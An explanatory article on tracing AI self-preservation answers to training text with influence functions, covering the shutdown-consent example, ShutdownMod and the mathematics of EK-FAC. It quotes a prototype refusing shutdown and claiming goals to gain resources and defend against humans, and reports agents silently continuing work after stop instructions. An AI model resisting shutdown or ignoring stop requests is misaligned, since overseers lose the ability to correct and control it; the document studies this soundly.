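# Tracing AI self-preservation answers to texts about AI in the training data

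## What it means to trace a model's answer to its training text

Training data attribution estimates how much particular pieces of training text contributed to something a language model wrote. Researchers use it to find the sources of factual answers, to look for errors in the data, and to study behaviour that developers never asked for. One such behaviour is the self-preservation response, in which a model expresses a wish to keep running, to avoid shutdown, or to gain resources or power in order to survive. Language models learn from enormous collections of human writing, which include a good deal of AI-themed text (fiction, journalism, research and commentary about artificial intelligence). Some of this text is about machines that will not let anyone switch them off. It may lead models to give self-preservation responses, and attribution methods offer a way to check whether it does.

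The standard example is an exchange with an early prototype of Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. Grosse (2023) opened a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, with it. A person told the prototype that an experiment had ended, that the team now had to shut it down, and that they wanted its consent first. The prototype called this unfortunate news, wrote that it "would prefer to continue existing and learning", and did not consent. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) traced this answer to pretraining text, where a scene with the fictional computer HAL ranked highest for their largest model.

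### How a model comes to give an answer

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is very small for anything longer than a phrase. Sixty tokens with a probability of one half each give about one chance in a billion billion. Researchers therefore use the logarithm of the probability, or log-probability, which turns the product into a sum, here about −42. Differences in log-probability are easier to interpret than totals. If a change to the training data raises an answer's log-probability by 0.1, the answer becomes roughly 10 percent more probable, however improbable it was to begin with.

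Most attribution work on language models treats a prompt and its answer as the query and divides the training text into passages. Each passage gets an influence score, which is the estimated change in the answer's log-probability, given the prompt, from adding one more copy of that passage to the training data.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge corpus and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to make the token that came next in the text more probable. In fine-tuning, they train it further on much less material, often by rewarding answers that people prefer, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant. The novels and essays about dangerous machines come in mostly through pretraining, but fine-tuning can also affect what models say about shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026),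 a study of shutdown answers in a small model, cites questionnaire results by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback.

A model also produces its side of a chat by continuing a text. Developers format the conversation as a script with a human and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's lines. The assistant is in that sense a character, and when the model predicts what such a character would say about being shut down, it can draw on anything in its training text about who speaks in such situations and how.

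### The counterfactual question

Training data attribution tries to determine whether a model's answer would have been less likely without a particular training text. In principle, one could remove that text from the corpus, train the model again from the start, and compare the answer's log-probability under the two models. The difference is called the leave-one-out effect. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats removal and retraining as the gold standard, but also as infeasible, because it takes a separate training run for every passage and a corpus holds millions or billions of passages.

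Influence functions avoid the retraining. Hampel introduced them in robust statistics in 1974, and statisticians used them to check whether a few data points had an outsized effect on an analysis. Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. The method uses only the finished model to estimate how its parameters, and therefore its answer, would shift if a passage were given slightly more weight in training rather than deleted. For changes this small, adding and removing a passage have equal and opposite effects, so a single calculation covers both.

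The leave-one-out effect can miss the influence of a group of similar texts. Suppose a corpus contains a thousand stories in which a computer begs for its life. Deleting any one of them may change almost nothing, because the other 999 teach the same thing, yet the thousand together may be the whole reason for the answer. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason researchers now question the measure. Another is that it varies with the randomness of retraining. The paper also points out that a high score does not identify which feature of the passage mattered. A scene from a novel could raise the probability of the prototype's refusal because it features an AI, or because somebody in it politely turns down a request.

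### Similar text, and the model's own account

Two easier procedures look like attribution and answer other questions.

One way to trace an answer is to search the corpus for text that resembles it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. It takes seconds to find word-for-word matches between a model's output and the full corpus of trillions of tokens. A match shows a possible source of the wording, but not that the model would have written anything different without that document.

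Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much the text that resembles a model's answer differs from the text that influences it. For each of 5,415 facts, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for relevant ones. BM25, a standard search score that ranks text by shared words, was better at finding sentences that stated the fact. Their own influence method was better at finding sentences that made the correct answer more probable, which they tested by training the model for one extra step on each retrieved sentence. Many of the influential examples they examined did not contain the fact. Some only reinforced what the model had learned about the kind of answer that fits such a question, or about which names are common.

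The choice of method matters for more than factual answers, too. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. They found low agreement between methods based on shared words, similar meaning, the model's internal states and its training gradients. For the shutdown exchange, a word search for "consent" and "shut down" could well return medical forms and notices of factory closures, but those texts may not have made the refusal more likely.

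The other procedure is to ask the model why it gave its answer. There is little reason to expect an accurate explanation, since the weights don't record which passages changed them and the explanation is more text generated by the same model. If the training data included many stories about frightened computers, the explanation may imitate those stories too.

There is also evidence that models know little about their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave on nine evaluations, including tests of caving to pushback and lying under pressure. When the models were given a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their actual behaviour (0.04). When they were given the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but they did about as well (0.28) when asked about capable AI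 agents in general. The models had a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, with little knowledge specific to themselves. They also understated their own harmful behaviour compared with that of a generic agent.

This result bears only indirectly on causes, because predicting behaviour is different from explaining it. Work on explanations is slightly more encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often. It still concludes that such explanations are useful behavioural evidence but do not give direct access to a model's reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds the practical difficulty that asking for an explanation can change the answer.

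### Copying, imitation and planning

By itself, the prototype's refusal fits several quite different explanations. Three matter most here, and under each one we would expect different passages at the top of the list.

On the copying account, the model stitches together sentences or phrases from its training text with little regard for what they mean. If that is right, the most influential passages should contain nearly the same sentences as the answer, or at least the same distinctive phrases. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) states a similar expectation, that splicing would make the influential passages express near-identical thoughts. In its weakest form, copying predicts only token overlap, where a passage shares words with the answer but is about something else entirely. Copying is the easiest of the three accounts to test, because an ordinary text search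 of the whole corpus would find the sentences if they were there.

In imitation, the model has learned how certain kinds of speaker behave in certain situations, and it writes what such a speaker would say in its own words. It can learn this from examples, as when a character in a novel pleads with the crew, or from description, as when an essay argues that a clever machine would resist its operators. The influential passages should then match the answer in theme but share few words with it. They need not be about AI, since a model could learn how a speaker who wants to go on living sounds from a story about a man dying of thirst. If such passages rank high, removing the AI-themed text from a corpus would leave part of the cause in place.

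Under the planning account, the model objects to being switched off because it has some aim and works out that it could no longer pursue it. Theorists of AI risk have long argued that capable agents might reason this way, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. Grosse and colleagues suggest that if this kind of planning lay behind a self-preservation response, one might expect to find passages about complex plans among the most influential training passages. They also note that the test could miss such planning, because a general ability to plan could draw on so many passages, each contributing so little, that none of them ranks near the top.

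A list full of stories and essays about machines is good evidence for imitation but only weak evidence against planning, since planning might leave no visible trace in such a list. Grosse and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, arguing that if imitation is enough to explain the answer, we don't need a more elaborate explanation. That is a reasonable default, though it rests on simplicity rather than measurement.

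The influential passages are also easy to misread. The training data includes articles and forum posts arguing that a machine needs to stay on to reach its goals, and a model can repeat that conclusion without doing the reasoning. So if an essay on why AIs would plan to survive turns up as influential, that is evidence for imitation, even though the essay is about planning.

The accounts are also compatible. A model could pick up from fiction the idea that an AI wants to survive, and then plan competently for its own survival.

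### Saying and acting

Everything so far concerns what a model writes. Grosse said the prototype could not prevent its own shutdown. He cared about its answers because whatever a model writes becomes part of the text it continues from, so a stated wish to avoid shutdown could affect what it does much later, when it may be able to act.

Still, whether a model would act on such answers needs separate evidence. The study of shutdown answers in a small model mentioned above treats a stated preference to stay on as a self-preservation-like response, explicitly not as proof of an objective, motive or intention. Behaviour in staged scenarios is also hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and finds weak positive evidence in both. Some models in those scenarios reasoned about the good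 of the organisation rather than their own survival, and the review concludes that the evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by the scenario's design.

*ShutdownMod* (2026), by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, tests how AI agents act when told to stop. It takes a recording of an agent at work, usually on a programming task, cuts it off and inserts an instruction to stop. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from its real operator. Carrying on with the task counts as not complying. The researchers ran 63,000 such tests on seven models, using two programming benchmarks and a set of recorded sessions with real developers. The agents failed to stop in 0.8 and 3.6 percent of cases on the benchmarks and in 1.4 percent on the developer sessions. The highest rate was 11.7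 percent, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on one benchmark, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent in all three settings.

Those low figures depend on the signature check. When the request arrived as plain text with no way to verify it, Fable 5's failure rate rose from 0 to 23 percent on the harder of the two benchmarks, and Qwen's rose from 11.7 to 47.5 percent. In most of the additional failures, the agent silently kept working.

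The agents gave very different reasons from the prototype's. They doubted that the request was genuine, put the task first, or wanted to finish something nearly done. Biyani and colleagues sorted these reasons into categories, and none of the named categories is a wish to go on existing. However, many agents gave no reason at all, and the researchers do not take the stated reasons as proof of motive. Self-preservation in the fiction and in the prototype's answer is about wanting to live, whereas the failure to stop in this test looks more like an unwillingness to drop the job, so we should not assume that the same training passages led to both.

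*ShutdownMod* measures whether an agent obeys a request to stop, not whether it would try to prevent the request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to ask would score as fully compliant. The Claude prototype could influence the decision only through what it said to the person making it.

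## Choosing the answer and the model to trace

An influence analysis starts from a fixed piece of text, so researchers must choose which answer to explain, what to measure about it, and which model's weights to use. Grosse and colleagues analyzed three answers about survival and power, all from an early version of Anthropic's assistant, and their choices limit the conclusions their results can support.

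### The three exchanges

The researchers named the three queries shutdown, paperclips and superintelligent. The shutdown query is the exchange about consent described earlier. In its five-sentence answer, the assistant refuses, says it enjoys living and learning, and concedes that its existence depends on the experiment.

In the paperclip example, the person asked for a good plan to produce a large number of paperclips and added, "Let's think like a superintelligent goal-directed agent." The request refers to an old thought experiment in AI safety, in which a machine sacrifices everything else to making paperclips. The assistant listed seven steps. Several are ordinary factory management, but one is to defend the factory against attempts to shut down production, and the last is to continue until the resources run out.

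For superintelligent, the person asked only "What are your goals?" The assistant replied that it wanted to become super intelligent, acquire as many resources as it could in order to survive, spread its influence, and defend itself against humans and other hostile agents.

Some of these prompts are more leading than others. The paperclips prompt practically calls for a ruthless planner, and the answer is only loosely about self-preservation, since the plan is to protect a factory. The shutdown prompt implies that the assistant has a say in being shut down. Only the question about goals is neutral. Elsewhere in the same study, when a person asked nearly the same question ("What is your objective function?"), the assistant said that it wanted to help people and had no ulterior motives. The alarming reply was therefore one of several that the assistant could give. Tracing that reply can help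 explain where it came from, but reveals little about how the assistant usually answered.

Grosse and colleagues also mention that this version of the assistant often followed its role-play as a dangerous AI with a disclaimer that the role-play was unrealistic or unethical. None of the three traced answers includes such a disclaimer. Where an analyst cuts off the answer matters, because the analysis would explain any disclaimer left in along with the role-play.

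### Measuring the whole answer

Grosse and colleagues measured the log-probability of the whole answer given the prompt, log p(answer | prompt). The prompt affects how probable the answer is, but its own words don't count toward the total. In one of their simplest queries, the prompt is "The first President of the United States was", and only the tokens of "George Washington" count. In the shutdown query, all 58 words of the reply count.

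A model can assign a probability to any text, including text it would rarely write, so the researchers could take an answer from one model and trace it in another.

### A stand-in for the assistant

A large, fine-tuned assistant wrote the answers. The researchers computed the influences on four smaller models instead of on the assistant itself. These models had only been pretrained and had about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

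The researchers traced a smaller model because of the amount of computation required. They found that influence patterns change a great deal as models grow, and they are not sure how far their conclusions apply to the full-sized model. Fine-tuning is a harder problem. Many different settings of the weights could fit the small fine-tuning dataset, and the one the model ends up with depends on the training algorithm and on everything the model learned in pretraining. Current influence functions do not capture this dependence.

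Grosse and colleagues therefore limit their claim to how a response became part of the model's "initial repertoire" for fine-tuning, and leave open why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another. After pretraining, a model can continue the consent question in many ways, from refusal to cheerful agreement, and fine-tuning then makes some of these much more likely than others. If training on human feedback had strengthened the assistant's preference for staying on, as the questionnaire results mentioned earlier suggest it can, an analysis of pretrained models would not detect it.

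*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to connect pretraining and fine-tuning. Its method assumes that fine-tuning leaves the weights close to their pretrained values. It estimates how a pretraining passage shifts the pretrained weights, how that shift carries over into the fine-tuned weights, and how it then affects the answer. In a fact-tracing test, this worked better than the single-stage method of 2023, and the paper also applies it to dolly-v2-3b, a public instruction-following model. However, the method scores only passages that a search for similar meaning has already picked out. For an answer about shutdown, that search could discard a story about a human struggling to survive before its influence is computed.

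In the 2023 study, Grosse and colleagues also computed influence only through the weights of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), treating the rest of the model as fixed. Each layer of these models has an MLP, which processes each position in the text separately, and an attention part, which moves information between positions. Grosse and colleagues note that the MLPs hold most of the parameters and that earlier research had located factual knowledge there, but they expect to have missed some patterns. Bao and colleagues also found that the MLP weights contributed proportionally more than attention in their experiments. However, researchers who traced bad behaviour to fine-tuning data, discussed below, got similar results from the attention weights alone. Factual knowledge and knowledge of how a threatened AI talks may well depend on different parts of a network, so the evidence about facts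 is only a rough guide here.

### What a whole answer mixes together

The sentence in which the assistant refuses consent takes up 8 of the 58 words. The other 50 also contribute to the log-probability, so a passage that has nothing to do with refusing can get a high influence score by making any of them more likely. A letter of condolence might raise the probability of "unfortunate news", and a cheerful blog post might raise that of "I enjoy living and learning". Text in which an assistant speaks politely in the first person could raise the probability of nearly every sentence.

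Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *Concept Influence*. Their model, fine-tuned on misaligned opinions, answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, with asides about identity verification, privacy and free-speech law. When they grouped the training data that the usual influence functions identified as influential, the topics included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, which had more to do with the asides than with the violence.

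Any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights can replace this measure, though *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that some work better in practice. Even a small change to the measure can reorder the list. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. One of the correct documents ranked 582nd out of 1,000 when they used the standard loss, and first when they used the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)].

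The reason is that the standard loss scales each token's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token predicted with 99 percent confidence keeps only a hundredth of its weight, even if it is the word that states the fact. Using log-odds removes this factor. The result comes from single-token answers to factual questions, so we can't infer from it which measure is best for a paragraph about wanting to live, but it does show that a ranking depends partly on the formula used to compute it.

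### Refusal minus consent

One way to isolate the refusal is to measure two answers and keep the difference. Take the shutdown prompt and compare "I do not consent" with "I consent":

margin = log p("I do not consent" | prompt) − log p("I consent" | prompt)

If the model begins its reply with the first phrase 4.5 percent of the time and with the second 1.5 percent of the time, the log-probabilities are about −3.1 and −4.2. The margin is then 1.1, which means refusal is three times as likely as consent. Both phrases start with "I", so the probability of that word cancels out. A passage that only made replies start with "I" would score zero.

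Influence scores estimate a rate of change, so a passage's influence on the difference between two quantities is the difference between its influences on each. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work for four passages.

| Passage | Effect on "I do not consent" | Effect on "I consent" | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital consent form | +0.05 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Story of a computer that begs to stay on | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
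| Transcript of a polite assistant | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Essay against agreeing to one's own death | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.02 |

The consent form ranks first by the refusal alone, because it makes all talk of consent more likely, but it ranks last by the margin, where the story comes first. The essay would not have shown up in the refusal ranking, since it works by making agreement less likely. Reporting both columns as well as the difference is useful because a passage that makes refusal more likely suggests a different explanation from one that makes agreement less likely.

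Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used this kind of measure to study grammar. They trained five small models on Wikipedia and measured how much more probability each gave a grammatical sentence than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, using several hundred sentence pairs for each of 15 grammatical phenomena. They then set aside the sentences that directly showed a phenomenon, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus, and trained again from scratch. For every phenomenon and every model, accuracy on unseen pairs fell further than after removing similar random sentences, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 on the others.

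This is good evidence that contrasts can find text that matters, at least in models of 67 million parameters. The experiments compared contrasts with random selection and word matching, so they do not show that a contrast works better than the probability of the whole sentence. Sindlinger and colleagues also use contrasts in their controlled evaluation, described later with the other reliability tests.

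The second answer is harder to choose for questions about shutdown than for tests of grammar. "I do consent" would differ from the refusal by only one word, but few people would say it that way. Using several pairs of answers with different wording would be safer than using one.

"I consent" and "I do not consent" both imply that the speaker's consent matters, so subtracting one from the other removes the influence of any text that taught the model that a machine's consent matters. That text may be what we want to find. To look for it, one could compare the refusal with a reply like "I'm a program and have no preference about this". Neither comparison is correct in general, because they address different questions.

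In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) avoided writing the alternatives by hand. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, here harmful advice, makes it behave badly much more widely. They sampled ten of the model's answers to each test question, had another model score how misaligned each answer was, and subtracted the question's average from each score. Answers above and below the average therefore count in opposite directions, and features common to all ten, such as being in English, largely cancel. Retraining without the 20 percent of training examples with the highest influence scores cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to about 40 percent, and retraining without the 20 percent with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 percent. The same method could be used with the shutdown prompt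 if the model sometimes refuses and sometimes agrees.

### Tracing a trait inside the model

Kowal and colleagues replace the answer's probability with a measure taken inside the model. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called its activation. Earlier work had found directions in these activations associated with traits such as sycophancy or an "evil" persona. Their method, concept influence, estimates how much a training example would push the model's activation along one of these directions. The rest of the calculation is the same as for an ordinary influence function.

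They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had another model rate how evil or sycophantic the retrained model was on a scale from 0 to 100. They report that concept influence did better than ordinary influence functions across the datasets and traits. For the answer about revenge, concept influence found conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression, while ordinary influence functions had found tax relief.

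It was also about as fast as the standard method, scoring 1,000 examples in 1,170 seconds compared with 1,161, not counting a compute-heavy preparatory step that both need. A much simpler filter, which only measures how far each example's activation points along the trait's direction, took 57 seconds, but it sometimes failed completely when the training data looked nothing like the test questions, as with the faulty mathematics.

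Results on real data were less clear-cut. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on human-written conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 as it got better at following instructions. Concept influence was slightly worse than ordinary influence functions at picking very small safe subsets, though the difference was within the margin of error. It was better once the subset exceeded 10 percent of the data. The simple filter did best, since training on the 5 percent of the data it selected kept the evil score to 0.8 and matched training on the full dataset for instruction-following.

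Tracing a direction for "wants to go on existing" instead of the refusal could in principle avoid depending on one particular wording. But Kowal and colleagues traced fine-tuning data, not a pretraining corpus, and self-preservation was not among the traits they studied. If the direction actually tracked talk about AI in general, the top passages would be about AI whatever had caused the refusal, and the result would seem to confirm that texts about AI had caused it. A direction found in a fine-tuned assistant might also mean something else in a pretrained stand-in, or not exist there.

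### What to ask of a claim

When a study traces a model's plea for its life to science fiction, we should check, before looking at any passages, whether the scores were computed on the same model that wrote the plea and whether they cover all of its weights. A single striking reply to a leading prompt is weaker evidence than a sample of replies to a neutral one. If the scores measure a contrast between two answers, or a trait, the analyst should justify the choice of alternative answer or trait direction. If they measure the probability of the whole answer, we should ask whether the same passages would also have made the opposite answer more likely. Grosse and colleagues report which models and weights they used, but they scored only the refusal to be shut down, so we can't tell from their ranking whether the scene with HAL would also have made the assistant more likely to consent.

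## Computing how much one passage influenced an answer

Once an answer and a model are chosen, every passage needs an influence score. Influence functions estimate this score from a gradient for the answer, a gradient for the passage, and a curvature matrix. A gradient is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast some quantity changes as that weight increases. The curvature matrix describes how much a change in the weights would worsen the model's predictions on the rest of the training data.

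### From an extra copy to a change in the answer

Write θ for the list of all the model's weights and L(z, θ) for its loss on a passage z. The loss adds up, over the tokens of the passage, minus the log-probability that the model gave each one, so text that the model predicts well has a low loss. Training tries to minimise the average loss over all N passages:

J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

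Now suppose one passage, m, gets a small extra weight ε, so the quantity to minimise becomes J(θ) + ε L(m, θ). Setting ε to 0 gives the original training data, setting it to 1/N adds one more copy of the passage, and setting it to −1/N deletes an existing copy. The best model weights depend on ε, so we call them θ*(ε).

At the best weights the slope is zero in every direction, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss further:

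∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(m, θ*(ε)) = 0

This equation holds for every ε, so its left side cannot change as ε grows from zero. Yet the second term grows at the rate ∇L(m, θ*). The weights must therefore move in a way that changes the slope of J by the opposite amount. How fast that slope changes as the weights move depends on H, the matrix of second derivatives of J, known as the Hessian. So:

H × (dθ*/dε) = −∇L(m, θ*), which gives dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ*)

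For a model with a single weight, H is a number, and applying its inverse means dividing by it. The rest of the training data holds the weight in place like a spring with stiffness H. The passage pulls on the weight, which moves by the strength of the pull divided by H.

The last step goes from the weights to the answer. Let f(θ) be log p(answer | prompt), and call its gradient ∇f the query gradient. When the weights move a little, f changes by the dot product of the movement and the query gradient, meaning that we multiply matching entries and add them up. Grosse and colleagues use this result with a modified matrix in place of H:

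influence of m = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ)

Here θ denotes the weights at the end of pretraining, and G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the curvature matrix. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number, called the damping, that adds the same curvature in every direction. The minus sign is there because the gradient of the loss points towards weights that make the passage less likely, and learning moves the weights in the opposite direction.

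Multiplying the result by 1/N gives the effect of one added copy. N is the same for every passage, so this step does not affect the ranking.

Researchers first multiply the query gradient by the inverse matrix. Neither depends on the passage, so they do this once and then take one dot product per passage, which is the main advantage over retraining.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights and the query gradient is (1, 1), so raising either weight makes the answer more likely at the same rate. Learning from passage A would push the weights along (2, 0), raising only the first, and learning from passage B would push them along (0, 1), raising only the second. These pushes already include the minus sign. The curvature matrix is diagonal, with 10 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. The damping is 0.525, a tenth of the mean curvature, following the rule Grosse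 and colleagues applied to each layer of their models.

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Push on the weights | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Plain dot product with the query gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Damped curvature along the push | 10.525 | 1.025 |
| Influence | 2 / 10.525 = 0.19 | 1 / 1.025 = 0.98 |

The plain dot product ranks A first, while the influence score ranks B first by a factor of five. A's gradient is twice as large as B's, but it acts on a weight with a curvature of 10. Small changes to that weight have a large effect on the model's predictions for other passages, so an extra copy of A can shift it only slightly. Few other passages depend on the second weight, so an extra copy of B can shift it much further.

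In a real model, a stiff direction might control how often the model uses common words, which matters for nearly every passage in the corpus. A flat direction might matter only for a rare kind of text, such as dialogue with a machine that is about to lose power. Passages with large gradients along the stiff directions get large dot products with almost any query, including unrelated ones. *Steering by Influence* (2026) similarly describes the benefit of the correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

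The ranking also depends on the damping. Without it, B would score 2 and A would score 0.2. With very heavy damping, differences in curvature have little effect, and the ranking matches that of the plain dot product. In this example the two passages tie at a damping of 9, and A wins above that. Setting the damping to a tenth of the mean is a reasonable convention, but the derivation doesn't require it.

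### Why the derivation fails for neural networks

The derivation assumes that there is a single best set of weights and that training reached it. Large language models violate both assumptions.

Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights. Then (1, 3), (2, 2) and every other pair that adds up to 4 fit the data equally well. Moving between these pairs doesn't change the loss, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the formula divides by zero. Large networks have many such directions, and where the weights end up along them depends partly on where training started. A model retrained without some passage can therefore differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the passage.

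Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, because continuing is expensive and can lead to overfitting. The slopes at the final weights are then not zero, so the equation we started from no longer holds. The Hessian can also have negative curvature in some directions, and a small amount of damping does not reliably fix this. If the second weight in the example had a curvature of −0.5 and the damping stayed at 0.525, the damped value would be 0.025 and B's score would rise from 0.98 to 40.

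Researchers had noticed by 2021 that influence scores for neural networks often disagreed with actual retraining, and some concluded that the method was too fragile to use. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement into five parts and measured each one:

- **Starting point.** The formula describes a small move away from the trained weights, while retraining from scratch starts somewhere else and can end in a different part of the valley.
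- **Damping.** Adding λ has the same effect as penalising the model for moving away from its trained weights, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
- **Unfinished training.** When a half-trained model trains for longer, most of the change comes from the extra training and not from the missing example.
- **Linearisation.** The formula follows a straight line where the true response to a change in the data is curved.
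- **Solver.** Nobody can invert the matrix exactly, so there is some numerical error.

The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the gap across logistic regression, image classifiers, an autoencoder and a two-layer transformer. Linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give fairly accurate estimates, but of a different quantity from the one people had assumed.

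### The proximal Bregman response function

That different question has an awkward name, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It describes the weights we would get by starting from the trained model, θˢ, and minimising:

[average change in the model's predictions on the training data] + ε L(m, θ) + (λ/2) × (distance from θˢ)²

The middle term tries to fit the passage better, while the other two hold the model back. The last one penalises large changes to the weights. The first one penalises changes to what the model predicts, which it measures with a formula called the Bregman divergence:

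D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ)ᵀ (y − yˢ)

Here y is the network's output on a training passage under the new weights, and yˢ is its output under the trained ones. Suppose the passage says "cat" at some point, but the trained model gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.3. The ordinary loss would fall if the model gave "cat" a higher probability, whereas the Bregman term is smallest when the model keeps its 0.7 and 0.3.

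This objective solves both problems. When ε is zero, the trained weights are its minimum, even if training stopped early, because moving away from them can't lower the prediction term and always raises the distance term. The distance term also makes the minimum unique, at least near the trained weights. Repeating the earlier derivation with this objective gives −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(m, θˢ), where G is the curvature of the prediction term and λI is the curvature of the distance term. G can't be negative in any direction, and it treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights.

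Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three kinds of ground truth on small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured the change in loss on a test image. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimates and each ground truth, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
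|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Correlations over 20 deletions are noisy, so the differences between networks don't mean much, but the contrast between the columns is large enough to trust. For these models, influence scores were useless for predicting the effect of deleting one example and retraining from scratch, but mostly good at predicting the PBRF.

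If a scene with HAL has a high influence score for the model's refusal to be shut down, then adjusting the finished model to fit that scene slightly better, while keeping its other predictions about the same, would make the refusal more likely. A model trained without the scene might still have refused. A passage could also have taught the model something important early in training and have no influence at the end. In the extreme case, a passage that the model has memorised perfectly has a loss gradient of zero, and so a score of zero, however much it contributed earlier.

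Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect influence functions to miss training events in which many weights change together, such as when a new circuit forms or the model's internal representations reorganise. They tested how well their algorithm matches the PBRF, but did not address how well the PBRF captures the learning we care about. We think the scores are still informative, because text that can push a finished model towards refusing probably resembles the text that pushed it there earlier. But that is an assumption about how learning works, and the formula doesn't guarantee it.

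### Approximating the curvature matrix with EK-FAC

The curvature matrix has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 810 million parameters, that is about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ entries, so the matrix is too large to store, let alone invert.

The older solution never builds the matrix. An algorithm called LiSSA starts with a gradient v and repeats the update

r(new) = v + r(old) − α (G + λI) r(old)

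until r settles. Multiplying the result by the step size α gives (G + λI)⁻¹ v. Each step requires only the product of the matrix and a list of numbers, which costs at least as much as computing one gradient. The trouble is the number of steps. In the two-weight example α must stay below about 0.095, or the update overshoots on the stiff weight. With α at 0.09, each step removes 95 percent of the remaining error for the stiff weight but only 9 percent for the flat one, which needs about 24 steps to reduce its error tenfold. Large networks have a much wider range of curvatures, and LiSSA often needs thousands of steps. It also has to start again for every query.

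Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which builds on K-FAC, a method Martens and Grosse developed in 2015 to speed up training. Both methods replace the matrix with a much smaller approximation that they can invert directly.

K-FAC ignores interactions between the weights of different layers. It keeps one square block of the curvature matrix for each layer and treats everything outside the blocks as zero.

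A layer multiplies M input numbers by a table of weights to get P output numbers. For a single token, the gradient of the weight connecting an input to an output is the input's value times the slope of the loss at that output. K-FAC assumes that inputs and output slopes vary independently, so it can average them separately. The matrix A holds the average products of pairs of inputs, and the matrix S holds the average products of pairs of output slopes. The Kronecker product of these two small matrices, A ⊗ S, approximates the whole block.

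For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block would have 16 trillion entries. A has one million entries and S has 16 million.

The slopes come from tokens the model samples from its own predictions, not from the real next tokens in the text. Using the real tokens is a common shortcut, but it produces a different matrix with worse properties.

**Faster inversion.** To multiply a gradient by the inverse of the block, we arrange the gradient as a P × M table V and compute S⁻¹ V A⁻¹. The computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so inverting A and S in the example takes about a billionth of the work of inverting the full block. Researchers invert A and S once per model and reuse the inverses for every later query.

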